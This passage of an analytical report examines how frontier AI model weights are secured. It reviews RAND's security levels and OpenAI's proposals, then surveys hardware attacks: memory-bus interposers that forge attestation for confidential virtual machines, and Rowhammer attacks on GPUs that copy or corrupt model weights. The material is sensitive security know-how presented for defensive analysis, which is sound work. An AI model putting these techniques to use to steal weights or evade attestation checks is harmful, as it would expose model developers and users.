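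RAND was less confident about the highest level, SL5. It wrote that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. It thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that uses existing technology but has limited connectivity and fixed software.

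The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND intended the levels as a way for companies to compare their security with what experts would expect, not as a standard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted the levels to protect research secrets.

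### Where the report covers attacks on memory

The list of 38 routes has no entry for attacks on memory, and RAND never mentions Rowhammer, which researchers had been studying for ten years. The closest techniques appear under several headings.

RAND put side channels in a category of unusual ways to reach data, alongside wiretaps and attacks on computers with no internet connection. Side channels let an attacker infer data from power use, sound, radio emissions or shared hardware such as caches. RAND reported that many people thought leaking a whole model this way was infeasible, because weights are so large and side channels so slow. The published speeds for reading memory with Rowhammer support that view. The more serious concern was that a thief could extract the encryption key for the weights. RAND also considered AI accelerators more vulnerable than other chips because they were newer.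 Side channels were among the attack routes on which the experts disagreed most.

RAND lists seven routes under physical access, from walking up to an unguarded server to a military takeover of the data centre. One is defeating the protections built into hardware. RAND's examples include opening a chip's casing, disturbing a chip with a laser, and the cold boot attack of 2008, in which researchers froze memory chips so that encryption keys survived a restart. RAND thought that probably only large organisations that carry out many physical attacks would develop the necessary skills.

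RAND listed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that exposed data left in some GPUs' local memory, among weaknesses in AI software and hardware, and wrote that the exposed data might include weights. That probably overstates the danger, since the flaw did not expose the GPU's main memory.

Several of RAND's defences would still make attacks on memory harder. The SL3 rule against sharing machines stops other organisations from running programs on them, but doesn't protect against a compromised program of the laboratory's own. SL3 also requires monthly searches of the premises for unauthorised devices. At SL4, guards and digital systems must prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. Only SL5 includes frequent staff inspections of the machines themselves for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

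The SL4 limit on outgoing data works no matter how a remote thief reads the memory. RAND suggests that all connections out of the protected area should together carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights each year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so stealing a full copy would take 20 years. A thief may need much less, because a copy at four bits per weight still works well and part of a mixture-of-experts model might be useful. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. For the one-terabyte model, a tenth is 100 gigabytes, which would take two years to steal.

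Such a limit would be hard to apply to a popular service. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens, which is enough for perhaps a dozen people reading answers at the same time. A company could apply the limit to each server separately, but a thief who controlled many servers could then take part of the model from each. RAND reports a heated debate about these limits. Some experts argued that they would severely harm legitimate use, and the arithmetic suggests that their concern is reasonable, at least for public services.

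The levels cover only the theft of weights, although RAND considered protection against tampering important. A company could therefore reach SL4 without any check that would detect flipped bits in its weights. SL3 does require companies to compare their security software frequently with a clean reference copy, and RAND notes that they could extend this method to the rest of the system.

### Confidential computing at SL4

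In its summary, RAND lists confidential computing among the urgent priorities for frontier AI companies, but acknowledges that it is harder to implement than the others. In the security levels, it first appears at SL4, with the words "when available". The two recommendations are compatible if companies should start work early on a defence that becomes essential only against states.

RAND places it at SL4 because, from that level up, critical protections can no longer be trusted to software or general-purpose hardware. A state may know enough undisclosed flaws to take over the operating system, so the weights need a defence that still works when the attacker controls the host, even while the model is running.

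Turning on a GPU's confidential-computing mode would not be enough to meet the requirement. RAND sets three conditions:

- The hardware must protect the weights against physical attacks.
- The key to the weights must originate inside the protected environment and never leave it.
- The environment must run only signed, audited code that outputs nothing but the model's answers.

RAND noted that GPU versions of confidential computing did not meet the first condition. On a strict reading, nobody could have reached SL4 with the GPUs available in 2024. RAND's source was an NVIDIA document from July 2023, when CC mode was still in early access. The general release probably didn't meet the condition either, since NVIDIA promises protection only against basic physical attacks in its 2025 white paper.

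In mid-2024, the report called the technology "still nascent and not production-ready" but feasible in the near term. That was reasonable even though NVIDIA was already selling it, because CC mode could not at first protect a model spread over several GPUs.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI began from the fact that weights have to be online to be useful. Owners of cryptocurrency wallets and the authorities that issue the internet's root security certificates can keep their keys offline, but a company that serves a model cannot do the same with its weights, because users' requests have to reach the machines that hold them.

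OpenAI proposed six measures, the first of which was trusted computing for AI accelerators. The others were stronger isolation of networks and customers, better physical security in data centres, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and continued research with several overlapping controls.

With trusted computing, each GPU would prove cryptographically that it was genuine and unaltered. The weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU, so an intruder who had taken over the storage or the host would find only encrypted files. Each GPU would also have its own cryptographic identity, so the owner could encrypt the weights for one GPU or a chosen group, and a thief who copied the files could not use them on any other hardware.

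These steps protect the weights on their way to the GPU but not in its memory, where OpenAI relied on its other measures. It wanted system designs to eliminate whole classes of flaws that could let one customer reach another's weights. Rowhammer is one such flaw, but OpenAI did not explain how to eliminate it. The company also wanted to keep out unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and it suggested research into remote switches that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in.

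### The evidence in 2024

RAND and OpenAI both assumed that confidential computing would become a layer that AI companies could depend on. OpenAI was more cautious, writing that success was "far from given". It pointed to past vulnerabilities in confidential computing on CPUs and advised companies to plan for individual controls to fail. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology mattered, although they disagreed about much else at SL4. Their agreement is not evidence that anyone had tested it against determined attackers. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, worked at Pattern Labs, which later designed a confidential-computing system with Anthropic.

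There were good reasons for optimism. CPUs had offered similar protections for years, and NVIDIA had added them to a GPU that AI companies were already using. Encrypting the PCIe link would stop a method that researchers had used in 2021 to copy whole image classifiers. No one had published a Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card.

The lack of a published attack was weak evidence, though, because few outsiders had looked for one. A year later, Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* still described vendors and cloud providers as developing protection for accelerators with little input from other security researchers. It listed protecting the accelerator's own memory among the unsolved problems.

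Attacks on other hardware gave more reason for doubt. By 2021 researchers had defeated both target row refresh and error correction on some server memory, and in 2023 they flipped bits in HBM2 on laboratory test boards. RAND also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in how CPUs run instructions ahead of time, and notes that researchers had repeatedly found similar ones, most recently in August 2023.

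Confidential computing also adds fewer independent layers of security than it may seem to, because breaking into the confidential virtual machine on the CPU defeats the GPU's protection too. A company that counted the two as separate layers would overestimate its security.

RAND's decision to put protection against physical attacks on hardware at SL4 depended on most criminals and employees being unable to carry out such attacks. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, some of whom can get near the servers. If a technician with modest equipment could defeat memory encryption, RAND's rule would put protection against physical attacks at SL3, which does not require confidential computing.

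## Devices on the memory bus that defeat confidential virtual machines, December 2024 to September 2026

In December 2024, seven months after RAND's report, researchers got past the memory protection of AMD server processors with equipment costing less than ten dollars. Four more attacks followed by September 2026, none needing more than about $1,000 of equipment. All five work on the CPU's side, against confidential virtual machines or Intel's older SGX, which isolates a single program in a protected area called an enclave. They matter for weights because a GPU's CC mode depends on the CPU's protection.

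### What server memory encryption leaves out

Encryption keeps data confidential, but a program also needs guarantees that nobody has altered its data (integrity) and that it is reading the latest version (freshness). Hardware can provide all three protections. The version of SGX that Intel built for PCs mixed into the encryption a value that changed with every write, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against physical attacks.

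Detecting an old copy of data is difficult in a large memory because the processor has to keep some record of the latest write to every block. It could use a counter for each block, but the counters are also stored in memory, so they need counters of their own, and so on up to a few that never leave the chip. One read then triggers several others. Storing eight bytes of checking data for every 64 bytes would also take 125 gigabytes for each terabyte protected.

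Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, trace the weaker encryption in server processors to Intel's aim of raising protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The server version of SGX (Scalable SGX), Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP all omit freshness checks, which detect the replay of old data. TDX and SEV-SNP still guard against tampering by software, because the processor records which virtual machine owns each memory page and rejects writes from other software. A device on the memory bus bypasses that check.

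Server processors also encrypt deterministically, so the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same result. If a program repeatedly records the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, "yes" might always appear in memory as 4F1C and "no" as A290. Someone who sees 4F1C, 4F1C, A290, 4F1C knows that the first, second and fourth answers agree, and if they learn any one answer, they can read all four without the key. "Yes" would look different at another address, so they would have to start again there.

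This works only when a block of memory has few possible values. Each block is 16 bytes long, enough for eight FP16 weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. Secret keys are more exposed, because programs handle them in small pieces. Weights are not completely safe, though. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

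Suppose a program stores "Bob may log in" and later writes "Bob may not log in" at the same address. If the second write never reaches the memory, the processor will read the old block, decrypt it with the same key and address, and get "Bob may log in". Nothing marks the block as out of date. A tag proving who wrote it wouldn't help, since the old block still has its own valid tag. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

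### Two addresses for one place in memory

The December 2024 attack, BadRAM, broke the integrity protections of AMD's SEV-SNP. Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the computer. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that someone who changes this information can make the module appear larger than it is. Two addresses may then lead to the same place in memory. The processor enforces its rules by address, so a hypervisor barred from writing to a protected page at one address can overwrite it through the other.

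AMD listed its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors as affected. With equipment that cost less than $10, the researchers used the flaw to fake attestation reports and put backdoors into SEV-protected virtual machines, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. An attacker normally needs physical access to the memory module, but some manufacturers leave the chip unlocked, so software with enough privileges may be able to change it without added hardware, according to TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed, letting hackers infilitrate your devices*. The same article says the technique works on both DDR4 and DDR5.

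AMD rated the flaw as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10, and released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses. The attestation report now shows whether that check has finished, so a customer can refuse a server that has not completed it. AMD also recommended memory modules that lock the chip.

The fix relied on memory continuing to behave normally after the check. In September 2025 largely the same team announced Battering RAM, an attack on DDR4 servers that broke this assumption. It uses an interposer, a board between a memory module and its socket, that starts redirecting addresses only after the server has started up. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on AMD's attestation keys, describes this as evading a check that the server makes only at boot.

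Battering RAM worked against Intel's SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said the interposer allowed "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". It cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the university where much of the team works. Jo Van Bulck, one of the researchers, said the attack needed only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. BadRAM needed less access on a server with unlocked memory modules, where software might be enough.

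### Reading the patterns

Other researchers used interposers only to read memory traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an earlier attack of this kind, Membuster, which leaked confidential data from two programs, a spelling checker and a data cache, running inside SGX enclaves. Chuang and colleagues, citing that paper, put the cost of the attack at about $170,000. At that price, companies that relied on enclaves could argue that such attacks required a well-equipped laboratory.

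WireTap, announced on the same day as Battering RAM, brought the cost below $1,000. According to the online post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap took less than 45 minutes to extract a signing key from SGX on a server with DDR4 memory. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area such as an enclave or a confidential virtual machine.) With this key, the researchers could forge attestation reports that Intel's verification software accepted. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in enclaves, and the network sent them the seed used to derive its shared secrets.

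Intel described WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4. TechRadar correctly reported that DDR5 systems were less vulnerable to these exact methods, but an attack on DDR5 was published four weeks later.

On 28 October 2025 the WireTap researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that worked on DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and their equipment again cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack. The equipment could observe only one memory channel, on servers where Intel requires enough modules to fill sixteen, and the researchers had to slow the memory down so the equipment could keep up. Copying a terabyte of weights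 this way would be infeasible, especially as the data on the wires is still encrypted.

On Intel machines, attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel-signed enclave. Chuang and colleagues recovered that enclave's key by observing a single signing operation on a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning that it had all the required security updates. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report, including one for a machine with no protection.

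AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature did not stop an attacker from reading the same data off the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not report stealing an AMD attestation key, but by May 2026 *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* had shown how to use software alone to extract the secret from which third-generation EPYC processors derive such keys.

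Chuang and colleagues also extracted a Secret Network key directly from the blockchain's own enclave, which gave them the master key that all its machines share. Better protection for attestation keys would not have prevented this attack, because it required neither the machine's attestation key nor an attack on the enclave that produces attestation reports.

### Passing NVIDIA's checks without a protected GPU

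TEE.fail's most important result for AI concerns how a customer knows where a GPU is. The GPU's attestation report covers only the chip and its firmware. For everything else, including the GPU's location, the customer depends on the CPU's report on the virtual machine that checks the GPU.

With a stolen Intel key, an attacker can sign a CPU attestation report for an ordinary machine. Chuang and colleagues did this, then presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. NVIDIA's checks passed because the GPU report itself was genuine.

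They demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs under TDX. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran with no hardware protection. Anyone who trusted the attestation reports would have sent data to a machine whose operator could read everything. A laboratory that released the key to its weights because of such reports would expose the weights in the same way.

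Chuang and colleagues defeated the customer's means of telling a protected machine from an unprotected one. They did not read HBM, extract the secret key inside a GPU, forge NVIDIA's signature, or show a way into a GPU that was actually running in CC mode. Their attack did not expose weights that a protected GPU already held.

The stolen key could come from any Intel machine in good standing, not only the laboratory's own server, so an attacker could buy a server and work on it in private. Guards around a data centre wouldn't help if the laboratory's key service trusted every genuine Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing the individual processors known to be in secure places and sending secrets only to those. Some blockchain projects began doing this, or checking that machines were in a trusted cloud, soon after the attack became public.

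A list of approved servers seems like an easy improvement for a laboratory, which already knows which servers it rents. A blockchain that lets anybody join would have to give up part of its purpose to use one. The list would not protect against a device inside an approved server.

### Writes that never arrive

Battering RAM does not work directly on DDR5, whose redesigned commands block its method of redirecting addresses. DDRop, announced in September 2026 by researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, instead exploits the lack of freshness checks, which would confirm that memory holds the latest data written. Its interposer drops chosen writes without the processor detecting the failure, so the old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly.

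According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call DDRop the first active interposer attack on DDR5, and the first of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it. TEE.fail slowed the memory, which might have alerted someone, but DDRop runs at full speed. Installing the interposer board takes minutes and a single visit, after which the attacker works entirely in software. The attacker must also control the server's hypervisor and startup firmware.

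De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of the parts at $159, assuming a batch of ten. That figure excludes development and assembly, so a first attempt would have cost far more with skilled labor included.

The researchers got their strongest results against TDX, which encrypts each virtual machine's page tables and lets only Intel's trusted firmware change them. They discarded some of the firmware's writes as it set up a new table, which left entries they had chosen in place. A virtual machine they controlled could then reach any address in the server's memory.

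Each virtual machine has its own encryption key, so an attacker who reaches another customer's memory still cannot read it directly. To get around this, the researchers switched the victim's machine into debug mode, a developer setting in which the host may request plaintext from the firmware. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working. They then restored the original data, and the machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. The attack did not require a flaw in the victim's software.

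The team also forged attestation without stealing a key. When a virtual machine starts, the TDX firmware records a measurement of what the machine is running. The researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then certified the false measurement, so a customer would have received a valid report for a machine that might contain a backdoor. Issuing new attestation keys would not fix this, because the firmware itself does the signing.

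TDX has a stricter optional mode called cryptographic integrity, in which each block carries a tag that depends on the virtual machine's key. The Hacker News reports that the researchers showed they could read a victim's memory and switch it to debug mode only in TDX's default mode. Cryptographic integrity prevents tampering with data under another virtual machine's key, but attackers can still forge the measurement in an attestation report because they are then changing data under their own key.

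De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop also affects Scalable SGX and can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors. They report forged attestation only on TDX.

| Attack | Memory and protection | Physical access | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5; SEV-SNP | To the memory module; sometimes none if it is unlocked | Under $10 | Faked attestation and backdoors in virtual machines |
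| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4; SGX and SEV-SNP | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Secrets from protected memory; corruption and replay |
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4; SGX | To the memory connection | Under $1,000 | A signing key and forged attestation |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5; SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | To the memory connection | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
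| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5; Scalable SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | One brief visit | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory in plaintext and forged attestation |

These prices cover equipment but not the researchers' expertise. They are still low enough to rule out one argument for ignoring such attacks, that only a rich organisation could afford them.

### Who is responsible for physical security

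Intel and AMD reply that they never promised to stop attacks of this kind. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), published the day the researchers announced their work, stated that the findings did not change the company's position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD had already said much the same about Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). A month later, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because the published threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks.

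AMD has sometimes issued fixes for attacks that can involve physical access. It released firmware against BadRAM, which its bulletin says can be carried out through physical access, among other ways. In December 2025 it also released updates for an attack that requires physical access and could run an attacker's code on the processor's security chip. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the threat model and the updates as an additional layer of defence.

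The attacks that AMD fixed may be the ones that firmware could fix. New firmware can check for duplicate memory addresses, but it can't change the encryption circuit in a finished processor. Intel likewise told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, could not alter its memory encryption.

In the vendors' defence, Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that companies design server TEEs for data centres, where the operator is supposed to provide physical security. An attacker must both control the host's software and handle the hardware, and a well-run cloud company gives those powers to different employees. The assumption of physical security is least suited to blockchains that accept a machine from anywhere if its attestation is valid, since the machine's owner has both powers and nobody is guarding it.

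The researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the operator. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) sums up the sales pitch as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". Wilke (2025) writes in a doctoral thesis that access rules are supposed to stop hostile software and memory encryption is supposed to stop physical attacks. By that description, the encryption is meant to stop interposers. Schneier, a security technologist, likewise calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

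The vendors' marketing makes their position harder to defend. In its *2026 Intel Platform Security Report*, Intel (2026) advertises its confidential computing as "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page, organisations have used TEEs to train proprietary AI models. NVIDIA's white paper states a goal of withstanding interposers on DDR memory, so a customer who read only that paper would expect a protection that neither Intel nor AMD promises.

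Which side is right depends partly on whom the customer fears. If the customer is worried about malware on the host or a careless administrator, these attacks change little, because malware can't install a circuit board. If the worry is the cloud company itself, or a government that can give it orders, then one organisation controls both the software and the building, and the vendors' exclusion removes much of what the customer is paying for. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways a device could get into a server. Guards at the data centre would not prevent tampering during delivery, because the server would already contain the device when it arrived.

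A proper fix would need new processors. According to TechRadar, the likely changes are encryption that gives a different result each time the same data is encrypted, or integrity and freshness checks. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* described waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic that year and proposed instead that an organisation vouch for the machines it runs. Customers would then know who has custody of a server, but they would still have to trust that organisation's staff.

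Programs can protect some of their own secrets in the meantime. A reader's comment under Schneier's article quotes a suggestion from the researchers to put a changing counter beside each piece of data before the processor encrypts it, so that the same value no longer produces the same ciphertext. A 64-bit counter for every 64 bits doubles the memory needed, which would be acceptable for a handful of keys but expensive for a terabyte of weights. The counter also wouldn't stop DDRop by itself, because an old block would come back with its old counter, and the program would notice only if it had stored the latest counter somewhere safe.

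## Rowhammer reaches graphics processors, July 2025 to April 2026

In July 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto changed data in a GPU's own memory with an ordinary program running on the card. This didn't require opening the server, as installing an interposer does, and none of the five attacks on confidential virtual machines changed data in GPU memory. The researchers flipped eight bits, which was enough to ruin several small image models. By April 2026 three more attacks had used flipped bits to take over all of a GPU's memory, and then the computer it was plugged into.

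### Why graphics memory seemed hard to attack

Rowhammer works only if the attacker can find rows in the same bank and open them fast enough, and GPUs made both difficult. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can see the physical addresses of data in main memory, and researchers had already worked out how processors map those addresses to banks. NVIDIA's GPUs hide physical addresses even from privileged software, and the company does not publish the mapping.

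GPU memory also takes longer to respond, about 300 nanoseconds per request compared with about 60 on a CPU, because designers prioritise moving a lot of data at once over the speed of any single request. It refreshes more often too, every 22 milliseconds on the A6000 compared with every 32 to 64 in CPU memory. When Lin and colleagues in Toronto tried a simple program of the kind that works on CPUs, it opened rows about 90,000 times in 32 milliseconds, far below the roughly 700,000 the memory could handle. Graphics memory also had undocumented defences, and no public test equipment existed for studying them.

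The team recovered the layout by timing memory accesses, and found that it stayed the same between runs. To make up for the slow memory, they ran thousands of threads at once on the GPU, and reached about 620,000 row openings.

The team needed most of that speed because the A6000's memory turned out to have a defence much like target row refresh, and the attacker had to divide the openings among many rows to overwhelm it. That left each row with about 16,000 openings per refresh period, and the weakest cell the team found needed 12,300 to flip. GPUs had looked safe partly because nobody had yet made full use of their parallelism.

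### Eight flips on one card

The team's attack, GPUHammer, searched four of the A6000's 384 banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip, with at least one in each of the four. If the other banks are similar, the whole card would have several hundred such bits.

To show what a flip could do, Lin and colleagues let an attacker's program and a victim's program take turns on the same GPU. The victim ran five image-recognition models in FP16. Two of the four flips they tried changed the top exponent bit of a weight. Each of these cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, the best of the five models, from 80.3 percent to below 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other four models did just as badly. The remaining two flips changed fraction bits and lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

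The attacker did not know the weights, so the program shifted the victim's data by a random distance, flipped the bit, and tried again if the flip had little effect. The published figures are the best of 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99 percent of the accuracy. Random placement would probably be much less effective on a language model, where bits that cause serious damage when flipped are far rarer.

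The attack also relied on the victim's software using a memory manager whose behaviour the attacker could predict. None of the flips landed on the top exponent bit of models in FP32, although Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did.

### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of error correction

The team reported the problem to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025, and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out GPUs through their clouds. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and asked the researchers to withhold their code until 12 August. NVIDIA issued its public notice on 9 July, according to an article from The Register that Nussbacher (2025) reproduces in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*.

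In the notice, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on system-level ECC, in which the GPU's memory controller corrects errors. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA also warned that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". That hedge is reasonable, since Lin and colleagues had flipped bits on only one card. The notice listed products from four generations, though, including Hopper and Blackwell, the families that contain the H100 and B200.

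All eight flips were single errors, so ECC would have corrected them, but it was off because it reduces memory capacity and speed. On graphics cards like the A6000, the check bits are stored in ordinary memory instead of on separate chips. Lin and colleagues put the loss at 6.25 percent of capacity, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. Reading and writing the check bits also uses bandwidth. In the team's tests, ECC cut memory bandwidth by up to 12 percent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. An operator whose programs ran 10 percent slower would need about 11 percent more cards for the same work.

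The newer HBM3 memory in the H100 and GDDR7 in NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card correct errors inside the memory chip, without the operator having to enable anything. Lin and colleagues think this probably hides single bit flips, though an attack that caused several at once might get past it.

On 3 December 2025, AMD gave the same advice for its own GDDR6 cards, from gaming to workstation models, although GPUHammer had tested only NVIDIA cards.

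### Why a page table is a better target than a weight

Flipping a bit in a model's weights damages only that model and reveals nothing to the attacker. An attacker who flips a bit in a page table can gain access to other people's memory, as Seaborn and Dullien had shown on laptops in 2015. The GPUHammer paper named GPU page tables as a likely next target.

The attacker tries to flip a bit so that an entry points to one of the attacker's own page tables. Without any more flips, the attacker can then write any memory address into that table and read or change the data there, including another user's weights, prompts or program code.

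An attacker who controls a GPU's page table can also reach the host computer's main memory. GPUs often fetch data straight from that memory, so each entry in the table records whether its page is on the card or in the host, and the attacker can make an entry point to the host. The IOMMU defends against this by limiting which parts of main memory a device may reach, but many computers leave it off. According to Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, it is off by default in the BIOS settings, which control how a computer starts up.

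NVIDIA's driver offered some accidental protection. It normally keeps page tables in a separate region from users' data, so a program cannot hammer the rows next to them. Between late 2025 and April 2026, three teams found ways around this separation. All three presented their work at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

GPUHammer tested only one A6000, so it could not show whether that card was unusually vulnerable. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards. They flipped bits on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000s but on none of the eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, a newer workstation model with what they describe as a faster kind of memory, GDDR6X. They could not explain the difference because the manufacturer keeps the details of that memory secret.

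Their method also produced many more bit flips than GPUHammer's. In the same four banks of one card, it produced 379 flips and GPUHammer's produced 11. They achieved this by working out which rows are physically adjacent, which let them hammer a row from both sides, and by attacking several banks at once.

Hu and colleagues report an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte and write that their method can cause tens of thousands across a card's whole memory. The larger figure is extrapolated from small samples. An average six-hour test found about 28 flips, which at the reported density means it covered roughly 30 megabytes, and searching all 48 gigabytes at that speed would take more than a year. The 16 cards also varied widely, from 233 flips per gigabyte to 4,051. Even the lowest density would mean about 11,000 flips across a whole card, if the untested memory behaved like the part the team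 searched.

An attacker needs only one suitable flip. About 9 percent of the flips Hu and colleagues found could usefully redirect a page-table entry, so six hours on an average card would yield two or three suitable ones. Once they had one, the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials. It let a program without special rights read and write all the memory of both the GPU and the host. Andrew Kwong, one of the researchers, called the result "complete compromise of the machine", according to Schneier. In the demonstration, the victim program printed the location of its secret. A real attacker would have had to search for it, which access to all of memory makes possible.

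Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, extended the attack to the RTX 3060, an inexpensive gaming card. They found 1,171 bit flips on it and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware. These counts are not a fair comparison of the cards without knowing how much memory the researchers searched on each. The flips on the RTX 3060 do show that the fault is not limited to the A6000, although GPUHammer had found none on another gaming model, the laptop version of the RTX 3080.

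GeForge corrupted the page directory, the index that tells the GPU where each page table is. Changing one entry there can replace a whole page table with a false one, so a single flip gave the attacker access to everything on the card. With the IOMMU off, the attacker could also reach the host's memory and gain root, or full administrator rights. Schneier reports that GDDRHammer also needs the IOMMU to be off.

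### What GPUBreach read and changed

GPUBreach, from the Toronto team, became public on 3 April 2026, days after the other two. It worked on one RTX A6000, and it is the attack most relevant to model weights because the researchers tried to read some.

In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues copied the weights of a language model from GPU memory while it was serving requests on the same GPU as the attacker's program. They did this with 7- or 8-billion-weight versions of four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. Each copy was about 16 gigabytes and took about a minute and a half, or around 180 megabytes a second. That is more than 40,000 times the rate of the fastest covert channel between partitions of a shared GPU. In a separate experiment, they scanned nearly all of the card's 48 gigabytes in under five minutes.

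The researchers then tried to identify the model they had copied by comparing simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, with those of known models. They scored the similarity, with 1 being a perfect match. Copies scored 0.97 or higher against their own family, including versions that other developers had trained further. Most scored near zero against the wrong family, but the Mistral models scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so the method separates some families only narrowly.

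Identifying a model's family achieves much less than stealing the model. The scores could not be used to distinguish a private, retrained version of Llama 3 from the public one, and the changes made by retraining may be all that a company wants to protect. Lin and colleagues report no comparison of the copied weights with the originals, and they left rebuilding a working model from a copy to later research. The missing test probably matters less here than it would for RAMBleed, where the attacker has to guess each bit and often gets it wrong. Once GPUBreach controls the page table, it reads memory normally, so there is little reason to expect errors. However, the models were small enough to fit on one card. To steal a larger one, a thief would need the same access to every card that held part of it.

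GPUBreach could also steal data that stayed in GPU memory only briefly. Lin and colleagues attacked cuPQC, an NVIDIA library for encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which keeps a secret key in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds. They recovered the whole key in 44 of 1,000 runs. Wiping keys promptly therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since an attacker who can wait for many key exchanges will eventually recover a key.

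### Ruining a model without touching its weights

An operator who suspects tampering can compare the weights in memory with the originals. That comparison would not detect the tampering in another experiment, in which Lin and colleagues altered the code that multiplies the weights but not the weights themselves.

Programs that run neural networks on NVIDIA GPUs usually rely on cuBLAS, the company's library for matrix arithmetic. While a model runs, a copy of this code sits in GPU memory like any other data. The code contains branches, points where a program chooses between two paths depending on a condition, and the team counted 5,436 that they might alter. Changing branches at random achieved nothing in 1,000 attempts over 24 hours. A more systematic search on their own machine took under two hours and found one useful branch.

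Disabling that branch cut the accuracy of all five image models from 57–80 percent to about 0.1 percent. The models still produced answers in the right form, and their running time changed by at most 7 percent. A cryptographic hash of the weights would not have detected the tampering.

Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy because users cannot inspect the code on the GPU. Its effect would be easy to detect, though, since a model that only guesses would fail any test of its answers. The experiment does not address whether an attacker could make a smaller and less obvious change, such as one that affects only some prompts. The experiment does show that checking the weights is not enough. An operator would also need to check the library code, preferably from outside the GPU, because an attacker who can rewrite code on the card might also rewrite a checking program that runs there.

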